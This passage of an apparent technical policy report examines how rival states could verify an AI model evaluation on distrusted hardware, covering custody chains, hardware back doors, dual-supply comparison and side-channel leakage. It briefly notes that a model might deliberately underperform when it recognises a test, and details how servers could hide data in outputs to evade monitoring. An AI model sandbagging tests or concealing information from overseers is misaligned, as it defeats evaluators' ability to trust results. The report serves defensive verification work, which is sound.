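2. **Quarantine.** If the anomaly recurs, the teams switch the server off, seal it and lock it in a separate room. Testing of the other servers continues.
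3. **Replace from spares.** The parties examine one spare, as they would for any replacement, and put another through all 60 checks. They open the quarantined server together, photograph it, and let both states' specialists study it.
4. **Redraw the lot.** If three of the eight servers end up in quarantine, or the specialists find a deliberate alteration in any server, the parties reject the whole lot and start again at the warehouse.

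The limit of three allows for real damage in transit. If one sound server in 20 arrives with a lasting fault, about 6 per cent of honest shipments will have two or more faulty servers, but only 0.6 per cent will have three or more.

Seals need stricter treatment because inspecting a cracked tag again will not change the result. A server should go straight into quarantine if its seal is broken and the journey log contains no explanation, or if both sides' readers confirm a firmware mismatch.

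The 0.1 per cent rate is an assumption, so the parties should measure the real rate, following Cankaya's advice to look for false alarms in advance. They could run the full plan 50 times on ordinary servers not used in the evaluation. If none of the resulting 3,000 checks showed an anomaly, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 0.1 per cent.

### Stalling

A party that wants to avoid the evaluation could use this procedure to delay it indefinitely. It could report anomalies that only its own instruments show, secretly loosen a connector, or damage three servers to force a redraw, which would mean buying another 40 servers for about $12 million. The vendor's home state could also press the vendor to revoke a certificate, which would make sound accelerators fail attestation. The parties should therefore use the revocation data from the day of purchase and investigate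 any later revocation instead of treating it as an automatic failure.

The two sides could agree on a list of checks, with a permitted range for each, before the servers leave the warehouse, and disregard any other test. If an anomaly counted only when both sides' instruments showed it, neither side could invent one, but a side that had altered a server could rig its own instruments to hide the change. A compromise is to let each side quarantine two servers per shipment without giving a reason. If the specialists find nothing wrong with a quarantined server, the side that objected to it pays for its replacement. Deadlines for each step would limit delays, and cameras over the test benches would make sabotage riskier.

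No rule can force a model owner to load its weights onto a server it says it distrusts, but a signed record of every check can at least show other governments which side refused and what the checks had found by then.

### Replacement parts and updates

Servers break down, and an evaluation may last months, so parts may need replacing after acceptance. Kouzes and colleagues advised authenticating equipment again after every repair or upgrade. A network card that arrives from the vendor a month after acceptance has not been randomly selected, examined or escorted, and the vendor knows where it is going. Each new item therefore needs its own chain of custody, starting with a random draw from several identical items.

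It is easier to take parts from a sealed spare, which has already been through the draw and the escorted journey. After any repair, the server should repeat all 60 checks, with about a 6 per cent chance of a false anomaly. Once a server holds the weights, the parties should avoid repairing it. They can switch it off, lock it away and bring in a tested spare. The failed server must stay on the site until both sides have watched its storage and memory chips being crushed, because it may hold the evaluator's questions as well as the model.

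The parties can accidentally let in a firmware change by installing a routine driver update, so they have to treat driver updates as firmware changes. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Nvidia usually packages part of the accelerator's firmware with its driver, the software through which the operating system controls the chip. An update can also change the attestation key, which the chip derives partly from firmware measurements. To confirm that the chip is still the same one, the teams should compare the certificate for the fused key, because that key stays the same.

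Both teams should try an update on the reference spare first, repeat the functional tests there and record new baselines. Before updating the operating units, they should ask whether the update is necessary, because the evaluator cannot open the case to read the firmware chips once the weights are loaded. Tolk noted that inspectors can often check software against a trusted copy without opening a sealed enclosure, but on a server this check relies on what the machine reports about itself.

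### The test instruments

Both teams bring scales, X-ray machines, firmware readers, power meters and laptops, and each has reason to distrust the other's equipment. Firmware readers are the most worrying because a tool that can read a chip can usually write to it as well. A hostile team could use one to plant the kind of alteration it is supposed to detect.

Vavrek and colleagues report that under New START, the 2010 US-Russian arms treaty, inspectors had to send their equipment to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it while the inspectors watched, and stored it between uses. The researchers consider the host's access during certification a prime opportunity for tampering. The treaty's instruments were simple neutron counters, and the inspectors' own checks were mostly limited to confirming that they could detect a test source.

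Two states testing servers could again use random selection, with each side choosing from several identical copies of every instrument the other brings. *Authentication and Certification Approach* (Warner, Tanner and colleagues, 2017) describes a checklist that could help with the checks. American laboratories drew it up for authenticating and certifying treaty equipment and tried it on a fairly simple handheld radiation detector. The idea was to test one copy thoroughly in the laboratory without damaging it, then use the results as a baseline for copies in the field. A server test bench would need a longer checklist, since a laptop is much more complicated than a handheld detector.

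Even with random selection, the two states could still disagree over whose reader reads the firmware last. They could avoid that dispute by jointly building a reader with no circuit for writing, which is a small enough device to make joint design practical. Both teams would use it for the final read-out, then close and seal the case before connecting the power.

Once the weights are loaded, any instrument that has been near a running server may have recorded secret information. The parties should keep these instruments at the site until the evaluation ends, in storage secured by a lock from each party, and then destroy any part that can hold data.

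## Alterations present in every unit, and designs that need less trust

The custody chain relies on comparing servers with one another and with earlier records. Comparison will not reveal a hidden alteration present in every unit on offer, because the servers and their firmware hashes would all match.

### Who could alter every unit

The obvious suspect is the vendor's state, which is the United States for Nvidia's accelerators and China for Huawei's.

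Firmware is the easiest thing to alter, since it takes only a few engineers and the company's signature. Baker and colleagues list abuse of this signing authority among the dangers of an untrusted designer, and think the parties would need a secure way to revoke the key. The two states can also make an alteration more likely to be discovered if they choose a reference version that the vendor sent to all its customers months earlier. Any alteration would then already be in data centres around the world, where security researchers could find it.

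A change at the factory requires new masks. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Washington or Beijing would have to press the company or recruit its staff. The change would be difficult to keep secret. A manufacturing specialist told Baker and colleagues that many people in a chip company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, because software enforces approvals, several layers of staff sign off and engineers test the chips for anomalies. That is one person's account, and a state might disguise the change as a bug fix.

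Altering the original design adds almost nothing to the cost, because the company is paying for the masks anyway. But the state has to act years before the evaluation, when it cannot know which model or questions the chip will handle, so it would need a general back door, such as a circuit that runs instructions hidden in ordinary data. If the state later became the model owner, it could hide those instructions in the weights.

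One operation of this kind lasted for decades. In 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The company sold rigged machines to more than 100 governments, and the agencies could read their messages. A customer who compared two machines from the same delivery would not have discovered the rigging. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, reportedly because they suspected the company's Western ties.

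A back door in an accelerator would be riskier. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, and many of the buyers have the skill and the motive to examine them. If a back door were found, Nvidia could lose much of its foreign business. The vendor's own country would also be vulnerable, since its companies use the same chips. In 2015 the American company Juniper found that somebody had changed the code in its firewalls. Outside researchers concluded that the intruders had taken over a random-number generator widely suspected of containing an American back door.

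These risks increase *C*, the penalty for getting caught, in the inequality *p* × *C* > *G*. But the expected gain *G* is also larger, because a back door in every accelerator is useful for much more than one evaluation. A state that already had such a back door would run little extra risk by using it at the guarded site, so the threat of losing the evaluation agreement would hardly deter it.

### Suspicion without evidence

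In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors, and the regulator published no evidence of one. According to press reports, Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the chip.

A vendor can't settle an accusation like this, because it would have to prove that billions of transistors contain no unwanted function. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system, and chip imaging cannot yet cover an advanced accelerator. Governments also have a reason to act on suspicion alone, since the states that did so with Crypto AG kept their messages safe from that operation.

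*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that such hardware should be tamper-evident, as in nuclear inspections, rather than tamper-proof. This makes sense for a server that someone might open in transit. But it does not help against an alteration made to every unit in a lot, so two states that adopt the standard must either accept that risk or find a design in which such an alteration does less harm.

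### Do the two states need a chip that both trust?

Baker and colleagues propose small trusted clusters in which each side guards against the risks that worry it. The evaluator supplies, guards and operates the computers. The model owner controls the room around them. It blocks cables and radio signals, supervises the operators, searches them as they leave and lets out only an agreed amount of data.

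An evaluator that buys from a supplier it trusts then has little to fear from the other side's vendor. The model owner is worse off, because it has to load its weights onto its rival's machine and has no independent evidence that the score is correct. Baker and colleagues would add other layers of assurance, including interviews and whistleblower programmes. These are among the few measures that could expose an alteration made to every unit in a lot, since several people must know about it, but Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

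Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful about existing hardware. Their 2025 Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, concludes that states could use it now to verify some AI agreements, but not rules about computations inside data centres. The report expects that five years of serious effort would make those rules verifiable too. One of its two schemes combines the protected mode that some AI chips already have with a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together, where neither can see the other's data.

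In an evaluation between rivals, this scheme still leaves China relying on Nvidia's keys. Harack and colleagues accept that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They suggest running a second scheme alongside this one, based on separate network hardware, so that the two do not depend on the same source of trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more pessimistic, calling mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and warning that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states.

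Cankaya thinks researchers should largely stop trying to build accelerators that two rival states can both trust. Under his rule, a party distrusts any chip that its own country did not make and assemble, even after inspecting it. This is a very strict rule. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, an American evaluator could not trust it either. Cankaya's solution is to have a small, simple device that the party does trust manage an accelerator that it does not:

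1. The small device sends the accelerator the inputs to a calculation, but not the answer that the other side claims.
2. The accelerator does the heavy arithmetic and returns a result.
3. The small device compares the result with the claim.

The accelerator may still give a wrong answer, but it cannot tailor that answer to a claim it has not seen.

Cankaya would put at least three small clusters in one isolated area, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. Each would use different hardware and software. All would receive the same inputs, and no result would leave the area unless the clusters' outputs agreed. He designed this to check samples of a data centre's past work, but an evaluation is a similar task. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to devices that hash all the traffic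 entering and leaving a data centre.

A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the version of Cankaya's draft on the LessWrong forum, objected that the states would at least need a trusted way to track chips, because a government could secretly build data centres. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem but treated it as out of scope. The objection matters less for a single evaluation in a guarded room, which isn't meant to find hidden data centres.

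### Old processors

*Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) describes a radiation detector for warhead inspections built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early home computers such as the Apple II. The chip's age makes a back door much less of a concern, because its designers could not have expected it to be used to inspect warheads. The system stores sensitive data only on punched cards. Glaser said that almost thirty years of research on electronic inspection systems had produced prototypes but nothing that was widely accepted.

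The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped the whole chip from photographs. It is far too slow to run a modern model. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 70 billion multiplications to produce one token (a word or part of a word). Even at 10,000 multiplications a second, a generous estimate for a 6502, each token would take about 81 days. But it could count the differences between two lists of 1,000 one-letter answers in well under a second, so old processors could do the comparing in a design like Cankaya's.

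The parties could also apply Glaser's reasoning to accelerators made long before anybody proposed a joint evaluation. Nvidia's M40, from 2015, was made on a 28-nanometre process, the newest generation in the Bochum imaging experiments. A few M40s could run a 70-billion-weight model slowly. However, each chip has about 8 billion transistors, too many to check completely, and a card that old may have been handled by many unknown people.

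### One evaluation on two supplies

Suppose China is evaluating an American model with 1,000 secret multiple-choice questions. The two states could divide the work like this:

1. The American model owner converts its model to run on two kinds of server, one with Nvidia accelerators and one with Huawei's Ascend accelerators.
2. The Americans bring the Nvidia server and the Chinese bring the Huawei server. Each side puts its own machine in a locked cage inside a shielded room with no outside connection.
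3. The evaluator sends in the questions through an optical splitter, which copies the light in one fibre into two, so that both servers receive the same input.
4. Each side has its own simple device that compares the two sets of answers.
5. If the differences stay within an agreed limit, the devices release the score. If not, they release nothing and the parties investigate.

Comparing the two servers' results keeps either side from falsifying the score alone. Their results would differ if the Nvidia server secretly answered from a weaker model, or if the Huawei server made the model look more dangerous than it is. Even a back door in every Nvidia chip could not falsify the score unless Huawei's chips had a matching one.

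The two supplies have to be properly separate. The 910B that TechInsights opened in 2024 contained TSMC silicon, and both servers might run the same open-source software or use memory from the same company. A third state that altered a shared part could affect both servers. The comparison would also fail to reveal a model trained to do badly when it recognises a test, because both servers would reproduce its poor answers.

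A party that dislikes the score can still sabotage its own server to cause a disagreement. Cankaya's third cluster would show which machine's result differed from the other two, but few countries besides the United States and China design AI accelerators, and a third state that bought its servers from Nvidia would add little.

### When honest servers disagree

Two sound servers of different makes can give different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions matters. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Accelerators split long sums among many small circuits, and different accelerator models split them differently. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change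 which one the AI model picks, and the rest of the output may then differ.

Cankaya thinks exact reproduction is possible if the operators record the accelerator model, the exact weights, how they spread the model across chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Software on a different computer can then imitate the order of additions. He has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights, using a program he calls an unoptimised proof of concept. Baker and colleagues report a specialist's warning that imitating an AI chip could be about 10,000 times slower than using one. At that rate, an answer that took one minute to generate would take about a week to reproduce. Cankaya's program imitates only the order and rounding of the arithmetic, which should be less work, and the parties need to rerun only the disputed answers.

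The parties can also compare the two servers statistically. Suppose they first run a public model on both and find that on 2 per cent of questions one server is right and the other wrong. In the real evaluation they would expect about 20 such splits in 1,000 questions, with about ten favouring each server. If a cheat turned 50 right answers into wrong ones on one server, the parties would see about 70 splits and know that something was wrong. If it changed only 13, they would see about 33 splits, of which about 23 would favour the same server. Chance alone would produce a pattern at least that one-sided, in that direction, less than 2 per cent of the time.

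A cheat who changed five answers would probably go undetected, but would move the score by only half a percentage point. The parties should therefore not agree on a rule that depends on differences that small. They also have to measure the normal pattern of differences between accelerators beforehand, because converting a model to another accelerator can make it slightly worse.

### What can still leak

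The two-supply design does not prevent theft and in one respect makes it easier. Each side's secrets, the American weights and the Chinese questions, are now on a server that the other side supplied. Neither side needs a back door in every commercial chip, because each can build whatever it likes into the server it supplies.

Much therefore depends on how well the room blocks hidden transmissions. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, which draws on a three-week study, considers defences that would limit them to a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, leaking one terabyte of weights would take about 50 years, but leaking the evaluator's 1,000 questions, at one kilobyte each, would take 27 minutes. A limit that protects the weights well does almost nothing to protect the questions, so the evaluator should never reuse one.

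A few bits can matter to the model owner as well. If a rival had already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights, it would need only the key, which is typically 256 bits long. Cankaya warns that in a room like this even leaks of fewer than ten bits could be consequential. The official results can carry hidden information too. A single score out of 1,000 can carry at most about 10 bits. If the parties released a list of the failed questions, a server that deliberately failed up to ten could encode about 78 bits in its choice of which to fail. Releasing only the number of failures would reduce that to fewer than four.

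The evaluator may want the model's full written answers, which have more room for hidden messages. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a design in which neither party has to trust the other's hardware. It checks how well an approved computation predicts a server's output. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output can carry. Here the Nvidia server could predict the Huawei server's output. Suppose the Huawei server could swap one token in 100 for a single alternative without raising suspicion. By choosing which tokens to swap, it could hide about 5 kilobytes in 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each, enough for more than 100 keys.

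### The custody that remains

Each state would look after its own server until it reached the site, so the parties would not need a joint random draw or a shipment with two sets of escorts. Without the draw, there would be no sampling floor, because no state would rely on a sample to trust its own machine.

At the door, each side would search and X-ray the other's server for transmitters, batteries and unnecessary storage. Both would then guard the cages day and night, because someone alone with the rival's server could alter it to agree with a falsified result, and comparing the two servers would not reveal the falsification.

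Both sides have to trust the optical parts that carry data into and out of the room. Cankaya favours splitters made by fusing glass fibres together, because they contain no electronics and an inspector can check them under a microscope. The parties could draw these parts at random, cut some open and seal the rest, as they would with servers but at a tiny fraction of the price. Power is harder to secure because mains cables can carry signals out of a room, and Cankaya lists a secure power supply among the open questions.

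At the end, the parties have to erase both secrets from both machines. One method is to fill all the memory with random data and request random pieces of it, which a server can return promptly only if it has stored them. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a large group of servers and hours for their drives. Some drives have spare capacity that an outsider cannot erase, so crushing them would be safer.

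The evaluation agreement would also have to deal with American law. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break export rules, so an American company might need permission even to convert its model to run on them.

### Cost and readiness

| Design | Effect of a lot-wide alteration on the score | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Full custody chain | Could falsify it | Warhead exercises tried several steps, but nobody has tried the whole chain with servers |
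| Cluster supplied by the evaluator | No effect if the evaluator's own supply is sound, but the model owner cannot check the score | Proposed in detail; small pilots of related methods have begun |
| Neutral data centre using chips' protected mode | Could falsify it unless a separate system checks the chips | The chips exist, but no such data centre does |
| Two separate supplies | Both supplies would need matching alterations | The parts are on sale, but exact comparison across rival makes is unproven |
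| Old processors | Very unlikely to affect comparison | Prototype for warheads; too slow to run a model |

Hardware cost is not a decisive reason to choose one of them over the other. With eight operating servers at $300,000 each, the full chain uses up 24 servers, including the 16 that the examiners destroy, at a cost of $7.2 million, and ties up another 16 as spares. Two supplies of eight would cost $4.8 million if Huawei's servers were similarly priced, and a third would bring the total back to $7.2 million. Using separate supplies saves more in time and specialist work, because nobody has to image chips or guard a warehouse for months, though converting the model and explaining disagreements would use up some of those savings.

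MIRI estimates that, for large clusters, the parts for its defences would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the computers they protect. One per cent of $4.8 million is $48,000, which would probably not pay for the shielded room, let alone the guards. The full chain needs a similar room.

Harack and colleagues think that simple devices outside the AI chips could take as little as several months to design, build and deploy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that new governance functions inside the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Two states that want an evaluation soon would do better to start with separate supplies. They could rehearse without putting secrets at risk by using a model whose weights are already public, which would show how often untampered servers produce different results.
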